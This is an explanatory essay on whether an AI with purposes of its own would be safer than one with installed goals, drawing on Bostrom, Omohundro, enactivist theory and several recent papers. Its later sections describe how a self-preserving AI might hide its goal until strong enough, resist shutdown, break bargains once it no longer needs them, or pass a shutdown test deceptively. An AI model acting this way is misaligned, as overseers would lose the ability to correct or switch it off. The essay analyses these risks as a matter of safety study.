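# Would self-purposing AI be safer or more dangerous than AI with installed goals?

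## What it means for an AI to have installed goals or purposes of its own

People decide what today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are for. Engineers write an objective into the software or train a system until it behaves as they want, and users then make requests. One family of theories in biology and the philosophy of mind holds that organisms instead get their purposes from the work of staying alive. A bacterium swims toward sugar because it would soon die without fuel, and nobody gave it that aim. The question is whether an AI system that got its purposes the way the bacterium does would be safer or more dangerous than one whose goals came from people.

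The answer bears on a well-known argument for catastrophe. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), many worries about advanced AI depend on two claims: artificial agents tend by default to have desires that people do not want them to have, and developers will struggle to remove all such tendencies before release. The first claim rests partly on the idea that a machine could have almost any goal. Theorists of life doubt that idea, at least for organisms, but they disagree about what follows for AI. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI more like humans in its body and situation, so that the same things matter to both. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is reassured that present systems, unlike organisms, do not maintain themselves and so lack the drive to survive or dominate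 that might set them against people.

A goal-installed AI gets its goals from outside, through programming, training or instructions. Suppose a farmer buys an irrigation controller and tells it to keep the soil in the fields moist, which it does by reading sensors and opening valves. In a self-purposing AI, any purposes it has arise from its own activity of maintaining itself. For example, imagine a colony of machines on open land that has to find its own electricity and make replacements for its worn parts. Nobody has told it to do anything else. If parts break faster than it can replace them, the colony stops working and eventually ceases to exist.

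An installed goal may differ from the one somebody meant to install, but it still comes from outside the AI. For example, the farmer may ask for a moisture reading above some threshold and get a controller that keeps the sensor wet and lets the maize die.

### Final goals and the means they share

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), supplies two of the main premises of the argument for catastrophe. It distinguishes an agent's final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve something else. One of these premises, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any degree of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

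By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That skill doesn't determine which end is pursued. The farmer could give the same controller the goal of keeping the fields dry, and a more intelligent controller would dry them more thoroughly. Bostrom's examples are an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

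Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is good and act on it, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. The system could lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp those facts and still plan very well. He allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

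This version of the thesis, one of several that vary in strength, is a claim about which goals are possible. It leaves open which are likely, and Bostrom thinks a mind's origins can narrow them down. He writes that an evolved alien would probably have motives related to food, injury, predators or offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these. The theorists of life can accept most of this and still ask about the goals of an artificial mind whose origins resemble the alien's.

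Bostrom's other premise is the instrumental convergence thesis: some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already made the underlying argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to:

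- model their own operation and improve themselves;
- clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes;
- protect that function from modification, and their measurements of it from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will be there "unless explicitly counteracted". He uses the same reasoning for each. In his chess example, from Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a system whose goal is good chess should get more resources if they improve its chess, and should resist a change of goal that would mean less chess. Bostrom agrees with the core of this but dislikes the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say that they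 have a drive to do it.

*The Off-Switch Game* credits Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, with this line about survival: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though no one gave it a wish to live. A clever enough irrigation controller could likewise work out that the fields will dry up if the farmer unplugs it in July. Russell thinks design can remove this incentive. In his slides for a Future of Life Institute (2019) event, a robot that is uncertain about its objective has a positive reason to let a human switch it off, because the human presumably knows something about the objective that the robot does not.

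The controller's survival therefore matters to its goal only as a means of watering the fields. If the farmer installs a better controller, the fields still get their water and the old controller's goal is still met. Bostrom similarly suggests that for software agents, which can copy themselves or switch bodies, keeping their final goals intact may matter more than keeping any particular body. Humans usually also value survival for its own sake, but Bostrom notes that artificial agents need not. The colony is a machine that would value its survival this way, or at least behave as if it did. Its purpose is to keep itself going, so replacing it with a better colony would not serve that purpose.

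### How a cell makes itself

What the colony does is called autopoiesis, Greek for self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela built a theory of life on it. The standard example is the living cell, a network of chemical reactions that produces itself. The reactions build proteins and fats. Some of the proteins speed up those same reactions, and the fats form a membrane that keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. As the proteins and membrane break down, the reactions replace them.

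*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines an autopoietic system by two conditions. Its components must keep regenerating the network of processes that made them, and they must mark that network off as a distinct unit in space. A car does not meet this definition because its own operation does not produce its parts, which come from a factory. A crystal does not meet it either, because a fixed arrangement of components defines it, with no continuing production. Maturana and Varela call machines like the car allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves. They also compare living things with devices that hold a quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. A cell holds its own organisation steady while its molecules come and go.

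This circle is open to its surroundings, because a cell needs a constant supply of energy and matter. Heylighen describes the organism as a flow in which resources come in, the body turns them into work and new parts, and waste goes out. Rivers and flames are also flows, but gravity or a store of fuel drives them from outside. On Heylighen's account, evolution has given living things an internal drive to keep the flow going and to compensate for disturbances.

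A cell can therefore fail in a way that a stone cannot, because it falls apart if it stops working. A system that stops existing unless it keeps acting to sustain itself is usually called precarious. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) note in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that organisms, for example, have to find food and avoid becoming food.

The irrigation controller is not precarious in this sense, because the farmer can put it in a shed for the winter and take out the same controller in spring. The colony is less clearly precarious than the cell. If its parts are steel and silicon, it could lie without power for months and start again, so it is precarious only over the time its parts take to corrode. Soto and Sonnenschein doubt that anyone could build a machine closer to the cell.

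### From staying alive to good and bad

The argument for moving from this mechanism to purpose comes mainly from the enactivists, a school in cognitive science that traces mind back to the self-maintaining activity of living bodies. Evan Thompson, one of its leading philosophers, starts from bacteria in a sugar solution, which tumble about until they point toward more sugar and then swim that way. In a passage quoted in *Living Systems* (Villalobos and Ward, 2015), he argues that sucrose is a real chemical in the water but is food only in relation to a metabolism that needs it. Once there is such a metabolism, some things in the surroundings are good for the bacterium and others are bad, and the standard for which is which comes from the bacterium's own continued existence.

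Philosophers call a standard of this kind a norm. By the same reasoning, sunlight would be good for the colony and salty air bad for it, whatever anyone else thought. Salty air might ruin the controller just as quickly, but that would be bad only because the farmer wants the fields watered. Thompson makes the same distinction when he contrasts a cell, which determines its own behaviour, with a bank machine, which humans design and control from outside.

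Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, set out to fill a gap in this account. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either keeps its organisation or disintegrates. It therefore distinguishes being alive from being dead, but not doing well from doing badly while alive. Di Paolo adds adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits within which it can survive. An adaptive system responds differently to changes that carry it toward those limits and changes that carry it away, and it acts to reverse the dangerous ones before it reaches the limits. Suppose that one colony runs at full speed until its batteries are flat, while another registers the falling charge and shuts down its less urgent work. Both maintain themselves for a time, but it is only for the second that a low battery can count as a threat while there is still time to act, and that notions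 such as illness, risk and recovery begin to make sense.

Maturana rejected the whole step. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* he writes that a living system "is not a goal-directed system", and in the part he wrote with Varela, the two call living systems "purposeless systems". (Varela later sided with the enactivists.) Maturana's analogy is a pilot who lands in complete darkness by keeping the instrument readings within set limits. When friends on the ground congratulate the pilot on a perfect landing, the pilot is puzzled, having only controlled some dials. The landing is part of the friends' description, not of what the pilot was doing. Maturana and Varela hold that purpose is likewise part of an observer's description of a machine in some wider setting, and not part of how any machine works, whether or not it produces itself.

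Villalobos and Ward side with Maturana against the enactivists on this point. They grant that an organism's sensing and moving form a closed loop, but a loop does not point at anything, so it cannot by itself make the organism directed at its surroundings. Interacting with some things and not others is not enough either. A candle flame depends on oxygen and does not react with argon, but nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen. The two features might produce purpose together, but the enactivists would then have to explain how. Villalobos and Ward leave open that some other argument might supply that explanation.

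Adaptivity is the obvious candidate for what separates the bacterium and the second colony from a candle flame, though Villalobos and Ward mention it only to set it aside. A flame that is running out of oxygen shrinks and does nothing to find more, whereas the bacterium changes course and the colony cuts its workload. That seems a good answer to the candle example but a weaker one to Maturana, who could describe the cut in workload as one more mechanism and the "threat" as something an onlooker reads into it. The disagreement hardly matters for predicting the colony's behaviour, since it will go after sunlight and metal on either description. But it matters a good deal for the idea that the colony's purposes are less arbitrary than the controller's, because if Maturana is right, neither machine has a purpose except in the eyes of an observer.

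### Language models and mixed cases

Present language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, belong in the same category as the irrigation controller. Heylighen calls them allopoietic and also "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others. A chatbot's answers go to its users and do nothing to repair the servers it runs on. Heylighen traces its goals to users' prompts, but developers' training also shapes what a model does in ways that no user asked for. Training also comes from outside the model, so the classification still holds, even for agents that work alone for long stretches. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex as sophisticated automation, because humans define their tasks and judge the results.

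Self-protective behaviour would not be enough to make a system self-purposing. Russell's coffee robot protects itself, but its goal is entirely installed. Installing survival as the final goal would not be enough either. A programmer could write "keep yourself running" into the irrigation controller, but the controller would go on existing whether or not it tried to, as long as the farmer paid the electricity bill.

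Some systems fall between having installed goals and having purposes of their own. Masumori and colleagues gave six language-model agents a kind of metabolism, in which every call to the model draws on a fixed monthly budget and an agent that exhausts its budget counts as dead. They also removed default instructions that cast the agent as an assistant and discouraged self-preservation. The agents ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, during which they rewrote the files that defined their identity and behavior, and their activity brought in a first small income from outside. Their persistence was in a sense at stake, but the researchers wrote the rule that made an empty budget fatal, people created the accounts and fixed the breakdowns, and the agents made neither the language model nor the computers it ran on. Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life.

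A self-producing system can also do a job for somebody else. Maturana and Varela point out that an autopoietic machine can be a component of a larger system without any change to its own organisation. In a bakery, for example, yeast cells go on making themselves while the baker gets risen bread. The farmer might similarly supply the colony with electricity only while the fields are moist. The colony would then water the fields for its own reasons, which would last until it found another source of power.

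## The case that self-purposing AI would be safer

In Bostrom's paperclip example, the machine's goal has nothing to do with anything the machine needs, so no need of its own tells it when to stop. Organisms seem different. A bacterium that did nothing but count grains of sand would starve. If an AI got its purposes the way a bacterium does, then perhaps it could not end up with a goal like that either. As an argument, the hope looks like this:

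1. The purposes of a self-maintaining system arise from its work of maintaining itself, so its needs constrain them.
2. Purposes that a system's needs constrain are not arbitrary.
3. The fear of catastrophe from AI rests on the idea that an AI could have arbitrary goals.
4. Therefore, that fear does not apply to an AI whose purposes arise from maintaining itself.

Few authors defend the whole chain. It combines claims from several of them, and some who supply a premise would reject the conclusion.

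The first premise has the widest support. Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, contrasts organisms, whose goals emerge from the need to survive, with machine learning systems, which minimise a measure of error that their designers chose. Veloz wants researchers to build artificial systems with goals of their own, but does not claim that these would be safe. Veloz proposes starting with minimal systems of limited scope and having safety protocols in place for any that can modify themselves. The second premise comes from the enactivists, who base a standard of good and bad on the organism's own continued existence. The third is a reading of Bostrom that leaves out half of his case, since he also expects agents to seek survival and resources whatever their final goals.

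Even if all three premises hold, the argument removes only one reason for fear, that the AI's purposes would be arbitrary. A tapeworm's purposes follow closely from its needs, and it still harms its host. To show that the AI would be safe, a defender needs a further premise about what a self-maintaining machine would want or how it would treat others.

### Many values that restrain one another

Heylighen's theory of value suggests one such addition. It begins with the organism's drive to keep itself going, which divides the world into things that help and things that hinder. That drive is too general to determine which berries an animal should eat. Natural selection could kill the animals that choose badly, but an animal does better if something inside it rejects the bad berry first, as its sense of taste does when it spits out a bitter one. Heylighen calls a mechanism that stands in for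 natural selection in this way a vicarious selector. He takes the term from Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, the study of knowledge as a product of evolution.

Organisms have many of these selectors, in layers. Even the membrane of a single cell lets in food and keeps out toxins, and Heylighen counts this as a primitive value system. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while sight and memory let it avoid the whole bush. Selectors that evolved later tend to be more abstract and to help the organism anticipate events further ahead. In humans they include feelings, beliefs and social norms.

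Each selector is only a stand-in for what matters to survival, so it can go wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous. Measures that people design go wrong in much the same way. Universities that judge scientists by how many papers they publish get more papers and worse ones. Heylighen thinks organisms cope better because natural selection removes those whose selectors make systematic mistakes, and over time it has added many selectors that make up for one another's faults. An organism never combines its selectors into a single score, whereas an AI with a utility function would.

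The safety argument depends on the lack of a single score. According to Heylighen, an extreme solution favoured by one selector is usually "moderated or held in check" by others that represent competing concerns. A hungry person eats without restraint and then, when less hungry, remembers wanting to lose weight. An animal approaching food hears a twig crack and runs. Heylighen cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal in a complicated world means keeping many connected variables within limits rather than maximising one of them. The colony of machines on open land would have to do something similar. More solar panels would bring in more power, but they would also give the hail more to break and use up metal needed for spare parts, so at some point the colony would do better to stop building them.

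Heylighen uses this account to argue against the idea of a superintelligence with one overriding goal. He also thinks such a system could never work out what to do in the real world. He does not conclude that autopoietic AI would be safe. He ends by warning that if people selected agents for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, those agents might compete with humans for electricity, for example. He advises against giving AI agents the power to replicate.

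An AI could also have many competing values without maintaining itself. Heylighen himself says that language models already show "a rudimentary analogue of distributed valuation", because they learned from texts by people with many different concerns. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that trying to keep a quantity near a target makes a system more stable than trying to raise a reward without limit, so a "paperclip stabilizer" is perhaps less threatening than a paperclip maximizer. But programmers could install a target just as easily as a quantity to maximise, and Kiefer is discussing simulated agents, which he thinks have no real motivation.

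A more direct objection is that the concerns that compete inside an organism are all its own. The balance of hunger, fear and tiredness may keep a fox away from a henhouse, but none of these is a concern for the hens. The colony would likewise stop adding panels once they used more resources than they brought in, but by then it might have covered the farmer's fields. Social animals do have some concern for others because their ancestors lived in groups. A newly engineered colony would have no such ancestors. It would have needs from the first day, but it would lack the selectors that evolution took so long to refine unless the engineers put them in, in which case some of its values would be installed after all.

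### Making AI a similar kind of being

Cannon adds that an AI could share human needs. He starts by objecting that researchers usually treat intelligence as skill at solving problems and take the problem itself as given. If a machine then solves climate change by getting rid of humans, they conclude that someone specified the problem badly and look for a better specification. Cannon finds the same habit even in Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about their objective. Such a machine learns what people want by watching them, but someone still wrote its objective, which is to satisfy human preferences.

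On the enactive view, by contrast, nobody has to tell a cell what its problems are, because they follow from the kind of thing a cell is. Cannon bases two arguments on this. His first is:

1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to an entity depends on what kind of being it is.
3. Therefore, what an entity values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second argument starts from that conclusion:

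1. What an entity values depends on what kind of being it is.
2. Beings of similar kinds will have shared values.
3. Therefore, if AI and humans are similar kinds of being, they will have shared values.

So designers should make AI as "ontologically similar" to humans as they can, meaning similar in the kind of being it is. Cannon takes a first list of the relevant features from the four Es of enactive cognitive science. The AI would be embodied, with a physical form that puts it in a particular place. It would be embedded in social and ecological surroundings, and extended, as a phone extends what its owner can notice and do. It would also be enactive, which for Cannon means precarious, living and metabolic. The enactive feature is by far the hardest to build, and adding legs and a camera to the irrigation controller would not make it much more like the farmer. Heylighen, who doubts that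 a body alone would give a machine feelings, observes that robots consist mostly of hard, inert material and need only electricity.

Cannon admits that similarity does not guarantee alignment. Humans are very similar to one another compared with other creatures, and they have still built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence. But he hopes that an AI similar to humans would at least see roughly the same problems as people do, and so would not interpret "solve climate change" in a monstrous way.

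Language models have made even this hope seem less dependent on a humanlike body. Heylighen argues that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in the texts it learned from makes that a plausible step. Models sometimes misjudge what their users want, but they can interpret many ordinary requests sensibly without having a metabolism. Cannon could answer that knowing what matters to people is different from having it matter to oneself. That is fair, but the case for similarity then has to rest on motivation, and the example of the nuclear weapons counts against it there.

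But "shared values" can mean wanting the same outcome, as two parents do when they want their child to recover from an illness, or wanting the same thing for oneself, as two hungry strangers do when each wants the last loaf of bread. Cannon's premise is plausible in the second sense, because similar bodies have similar needs. Safety depends on the first sense, and similar needs do not produce that by themselves. Countries have gone to war over water and farmland because their people needed the same things.

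Making AI more human would also make it less useful, as Cannon himself points out, because much of its appeal is that it is a tireless machine. A farmer who wanted a worker that needs food and sleep and fears injury could hire a person. Cannon does not think this defeats the idea, and suggests that it should make people think harder about what they want from AI. But developers would have a strong commercial reason to keep the advantages of a machine and leave out the human frailties. An AI that got hungry but could also copy itself and think a thousand times faster than a person would differ from humans in a way that matters a great deal for safety, since part of what restrains any one human is that the others are collectively much stronger.

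### From vulnerability to empathy

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio approach the question from neuroscience and argue for a machine that can be harmed. They note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without specifying whose goals. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps bodily conditions such as temperature compatible with life. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well homeostasis is working.

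Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair. Man and Damasio propose building machines from soft materials so that they have a use for such signals, and cite work on artificial skins that detect damage and heal themselves. Deep learning would help the machines combine information from their senses. A cut on such a robot's hand would count as bad for the robot, even if its owner didn't mind.

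Most of the benefits that Man and Damasio list have little to do with safety. They expect such machines to have an equivalent of feeling, work better in a range of environments, and help scientists study consciousness. But in their conclusion, which Nerdist quotes, they also predict "better-behaved autonomy", even if the robots never have inner experience in the human sense.

Empathy is supposed to link vulnerability to good behaviour toward others. A robot that registers damage to itself as bad might recognise a similar state in a person, register that as bad too, and so avoid causing it. Man and Damasio did not assume that vulnerability would lead to all of this. Science News reports that they proposed two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy, and that they thought a robot with feelings would be safe only if it also had empathy.

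Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed the idea in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They object to research on artificial empathy that teaches machines to recognise emotions and act as if they cared, but leaves out feeling. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, because a machine could read people well and be unmoved by their suffering. They argue that AI needs artificial vulnerability to have full empathy, which does not imply that a vulnerable machine will be kind.

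A machine that can feel harm to itself need not care about harm to others. Cats feel pain and still seem to enjoy hunting mice, and torturers know what pain is like. In Man and Damasio's scheme, the second rule is meant to turn concern about one's own harm into concern about someone else's, and designers would have to build that rule in. Much of the safety would therefore come from an installed goal. If the colony had a soft, sensitive skin but no second rule, it would have a new reason to keep the farmer's tractor away. Science News similarly points out that people may need protection from robots that are protecting themselves.

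A defender could still say that vulnerability helps a robot apply the second rule. Programmers who try to define harm in advance will leave cases out, as the farmer did when asking only for a moisture reading. A robot that feels damage has a richer standard for judging harm to others, provided that human and robot injuries are similar enough. This argument has some force, and simulations can at least test whether agents that feel another's need as their own begin to help. But it supports a machine that has both its own purposes and those its makers gave it.

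### Raising a machine that cares

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and the editor Shawn Coyne would try to develop this concern for others in AI through upbringing. They set out the idea in *Mentoring the Machines*, a book that grew out of a video essay Vervaeke made after the release of the language model GPT-4. Their announcement, *NEW AI Book*, described the book as a four-part series starting in August 2023. They also explained their thinking in an interview for the podcast *Into the Impossible*.

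Vervaeke argues that a system can care about information only if it is taking care of itself from moment to moment. Like Thompson, he begins with a single-celled organism that seeks food. In humans, he thinks, this basic caring has acquired new uses, as the tongue did with speech, and now extends to what is true, good or beautiful. A machine with no needs would have nothing to build such concerns on. Its makers could program it to follow rules, but they would then depend on the program never reorganising itself in ways they had not foreseen, and Vervaeke doubts that this can work. He would prefer to build an autopoietic machine with real needs and help it make a care for norms its own, as parents do with children, though he says of children that "there's no guarantees with them".

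Vervaeke and Coyne describe "thresholds", points at which people can choose one path or another, and don't predict that any of this will happen. One threshold is whether to give AI a body. That would be a huge commitment, requiring a great deal of mining for rare metals, among other things, and people could decide against it.

Kiefer also thinks that an AI must be able to value things before it can share anyone's values. He thinks this requires a system whose thinking and physical activity are inseparable, as they are in a living brain, and that software on a digital computer does not qualify. Even if such software seems to have human values, its good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that turns off its camera because it earns a reward whenever its sensors register no mess. The robot has no grounds for doing anything else, whereas a person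 can at least come to regret a habit and work to change it.

He also denies that living agents are selfish at bottom. The basic motive, he argues, is a tendency toward variety and exploration within whatever limits the agent's makeup imposes. One formal version that he discusses is called empowerment. Such an agent tries to maximise the quantity

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where S stands for the states that may result, A for the agent's actions, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when many different outcomes are possible. The second is small when knowing the action leaves little doubt about the outcome. An agent that maximises the difference therefore keeps many outcomes open and within its control. Kiefer sees the roots of curiosity and open-mindedness in motives of this general sort. A safety researcher may be more struck by the word "control". Kiefer does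 grant that AI with real motives would raise worries about self-interested agents. He also accepts that on his account plankton are deeply aligned with human beings, and that agreement about anything more specific depends on such things as culture and what an agent has learned.

An upbringing might supply those things, but the comparison with children has a weak point, because children are born well prepared to be brought up. They attach themselves to the people who look after them, copy them and mind their disapproval, because they belong to a species that has long raised its young. An octopus is clever and maintains itself as thoroughly as a child does, but nobody expects to teach one to respect other people's property. Parents are also much stronger than their children for years, which keeps most early failures small. A colony that could already make its own parts might not stay weaker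 than its teachers for that long.

The biologist Michael Levin, who also compares AI with children in *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, is cautious for another reason. He believes even simple systems can have motivations that their designers did not put there and cannot yet predict. He was encouraged that the first major ability his laboratory found in Anthrobots, tiny moving structures that assemble themselves from human cells, was an ability to heal. But he sees no guarantee that other new systems will turn out so well, especially those less like living things. He adds that societies disagree about which values an AI should learn, and that people often fail to set the example they would want it to follow.

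Vervaeke's own theory of intelligence points to a similar problem. He holds that any intelligent being has to ignore nearly all the information available to it, which leaves it permanently prone to self-deception. An autopoietic machine would presumably have the same weakness. Cultures have developed practices, mostly within religions, that help people see through their self-deceptions. But the machine would have to learn wisdom from people, and Vervaeke thinks many of them have lost touch with these practices and now live in a "wisdom famine".

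## The case that self-purposing AI would be more dangerous

If the theorists of life are right that a self-maintaining machine could not have arbitrary purposes, the colony of machines would have one basic purpose, to keep itself going. It could fully achieve that purpose even if the farmer's crops failed or the farmer died. Keeping itself going is therefore a human-indifferent goal, meaning that its fulfilment does not depend on how humans fare. In that respect it is no better than the goal of counting grains of sand. It may well be worse, because an AI that counts sand has to work out that it should protect itself and acquire resources, whereas the colony would do both from the start.

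Enactivists put the drive for self-preservation at the root of all value. Omohundro and Bostrom expect the same drive to arise in AI as a by-product of other goals, and it is one of safety researchers' main fears. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why. An AI with a strong goal of preserving itself has to keep people from turning it off. To be more certain of that, it could rationally end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by eliminating them. While it was still weaker than people, it would do better to hide its goal and behave well. If it learned that a new version was about to replace it, it might act early, even with poor odds of success.

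According to the paper, self-preservation will probably arise mainly as a means to other goals, but people might also install it on purpose. Some of them would be happy to see AI replace humanity, while others mean well and want a more humanlike machine to interact with. A critic could put Cannon and Vervaeke in the second group, although they have better reasons than wanting companionship.

Some objections to the standard argument also apply less to a self-purposing AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, perhaps including respect for what people want, and that survival can help with one and conflict with another. Concluding that the agent will resist shutdown therefore requires assumptions about what its goals are and how much each of them counts. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About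 to Go Feral* (2026), that the argument from instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. These objections are reasonable when the AI is an irrigation controller, but they matter much less for the colony, because nobody has to infer that it would seek survival as a means to something else.

### Survival as an end and as a means

Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, gives formal definitions of the two kinds of agent. One kind acts so as to maximise

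E[Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ],

where aliveₜ is 1 if the agent still exists at time t and 0 if it does not. E stands for the expected value, and γ is a number that makes the distant future count for less. The other kind maximises

E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ],

where rₜ is a reward for something else, such as moist soil. Existence does not appear in the second formula, but it is usually a means to more reward.

The first formula roughly describes how the colony would tend to behave, although the colony, like a bacterium, would not literally calculate the sum. The second formula fits the controller.

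The difference shows when somebody wants to switch the machine off permanently. The numbers here are illustrative. The controller's score is the probability that the fields get enough water this summer, which is 0.90 if it stays on. The farmer may have a newer controller that would manage this with probability 0.95, or may have no replacement. The colony's score is the probability that it still exists at the end of the summer, which is 0 if it accepts shutdown. If it resists, the probability is 0.3, because the farmer has a tractor and will probably win.

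| Machine | Successor | Score if it accepts | Score if it resists | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Better one ready | 0.95 | 0.90 | Accepts |
| Controller | None | 0 | 0.90 | Resists |
| Colony | Better one ready | 0 | 0.3 | Resists |
| Colony | None | 0 | 0.3 | Resists |

The table assumes that the controller's resistance would always work. If resistance had the same 0.3 chance of success as the colony's, it would score 0.935 with a successor ready and 0.27 without one, and the controller would make the same choices. The important difference is that the farmer can change the controller's choice by building a better controller, while building a better colony wouldn't change the old colony's choice, because its score for accepting would still be 0.

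A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad restates, covers cases like this. It concerns an agent with a shutdown button and rests on six assumptions, among them that the agent has consistent preferences, predicts its own later choices, and does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. It follows that an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers what it expects with the button pressed will reliably press the button itself. Under these assumptions, the controller with a better successor would switch itself off, even if the farmer had bought the new controller only as a spare.

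The example makes the controller look more cooperative than it might otherwise be, because its successor has the same goal. If the controller keeps its sensor wet while the maize dies, the farmer will want a replacement that waters the maize. That replacement might be worse at keeping the sensor wet, so the old controller should resist being replaced if it goes by its own score. Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their final goals leads to the same result. An installed goal therefore makes routine upgrades easier, but people most need to shut an AI down when its goal is wrong, and in that case the controller may be no more cooperative than the colony.

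It may also be hard to tell which kind of machine one has. A controller with no successor and a colony both resist shutdown, and Altman notes that the two kinds of agent can behave identically in most environments. Altman's proposed test uses a statistical model to encode the paths that simulated agents take through a grid, then measures how tightly the parts of the encoding depend on one another. The hypothesis is that the dependence will be tighter for agents that value survival for its own sake. The test correctly sorted 30 agents of each kind, whose objectives were known in advance. But it also wrongly flagged 40% of one set of control agents, so it is not yet ready for use on a real system. A simpler test, based on the shutdown example, is to offer the machine a better successor and see whether it accepts. But a machine that understood the test might accept only to pass it.

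### Bargaining with a machine that wants to survive

However, a machine that values its own existence has something to lose, and people can use that to influence it. Suppose the farmer doesn't want to scrap the colony, only to switch it off for the winter and restart it in spring. If the colony puts the chance of a restart at 0.8, accepting is better than fighting, which would give it only a 0.3 chance. Threats could also work if the farmer could make resistance more dangerous than cooperation.

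Neither approach would have much influence on the controller. A safe pause in July is worthless to it if the maize dies in the meantime. A threat to smash it matters only because the fields would then go dry, so the farmer would have to threaten the crop to put real pressure on it. An agent devoted to something outside itself may be willing to sacrifice itself. In an exchange with readers of the Human Progress newsletter, Boudry imagines an intelligent drone that has to find a target and then blow itself up, to show that a machine can act in the physical world without any instinct for self-preservation. Such a machine could also be frightening, because nobody could deter it by threatening to destroy it.

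But a bargain requires trust on both sides. The colony would do better to fight if it thought the farmer had less than a 0.3 chance of keeping the promise to restart it. The farmer would also need some reason to believe the colony. Bostrom suggests that an artificial agent could make itself trustworthy by adopting the honouring of its commitments as a final goal and letting others verify that it had done so. That might be possible for software whose goals are written down somewhere, but it is harder to imagine for the colony, whose purpose is supposed to come from its whole organisation rather than from a line of code the farmer could inspect.

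The bigger problem is that a bargain may not last as the AI gains power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI that was useful to them and too weak to overpower them, but that the deal would probably last only until the AI could do without it. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that it might not survive a war. If one of them found a sure way to destroy the other, the peace would no longer be stable. In the example, a colony whose chance of beating the farmer rose to 0.95 would turn down the winter pause it used to accept. Bargaining therefore works best with machines so weak that people could probably switch them off without a bargain.

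In *There is only one goal*, Freestone reverses Bostrom's picture by treating self-perpetuation as the only thing that deserves to count as a final goal, and everything else an organism does as a means to it. A partnership can serve this goal for both sides. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for example, houses glowing bacteria and gives them sugar, and their light hides its silhouette from predators below. Freestone cannot see what humans would contribute to such a partnership with a much more capable AI, and thinks it would obviously kill them. That conclusion is too quick, because a capable machine might still depend on people for chips or repairs, but the argument does explain why the offer of a pause might not be enough.

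The offer also assumes that a pause counts as survival. This question hardly arises for the controller, which can be stored unused all winter and then restarted. A precarious system exists only as long as it keeps working, and Heylighen writes that an organism dies if its self-production is interrupted. On that view, pausing the system would kill it, and restarting it would create something similar. Some living things seem to be exceptions. Dried seeds can sprout after years in a drawer, and embryos can develop normally after freezing. The process has almost stopped, but the structure it needs to start again is intact, so one could say that the organism survived the pause.

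The colony could presumably get through a winter in the same way, because steel and silicon decay slowly. A 20-year pause would be different, because the farmer would have to maintain the colony by keeping the rust off. But the easier a machine is to pause safely, the less precarious it is. If purposes come from precariousness, as the enactivists hold, then the machine with the best claim to purposes of its own is also the hardest for people to pause safely.

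The colony's behavior may not depend on whether it survives a pause in the philosopher's sense. If it is adaptive, it would register a sudden loss of power as a threat. Dogs struggle at the vet's even when the injection would save their lives. The farmer would need a machine that could understand the offer and act on that understanding even while it registered a threat.

### Danger without intelligence

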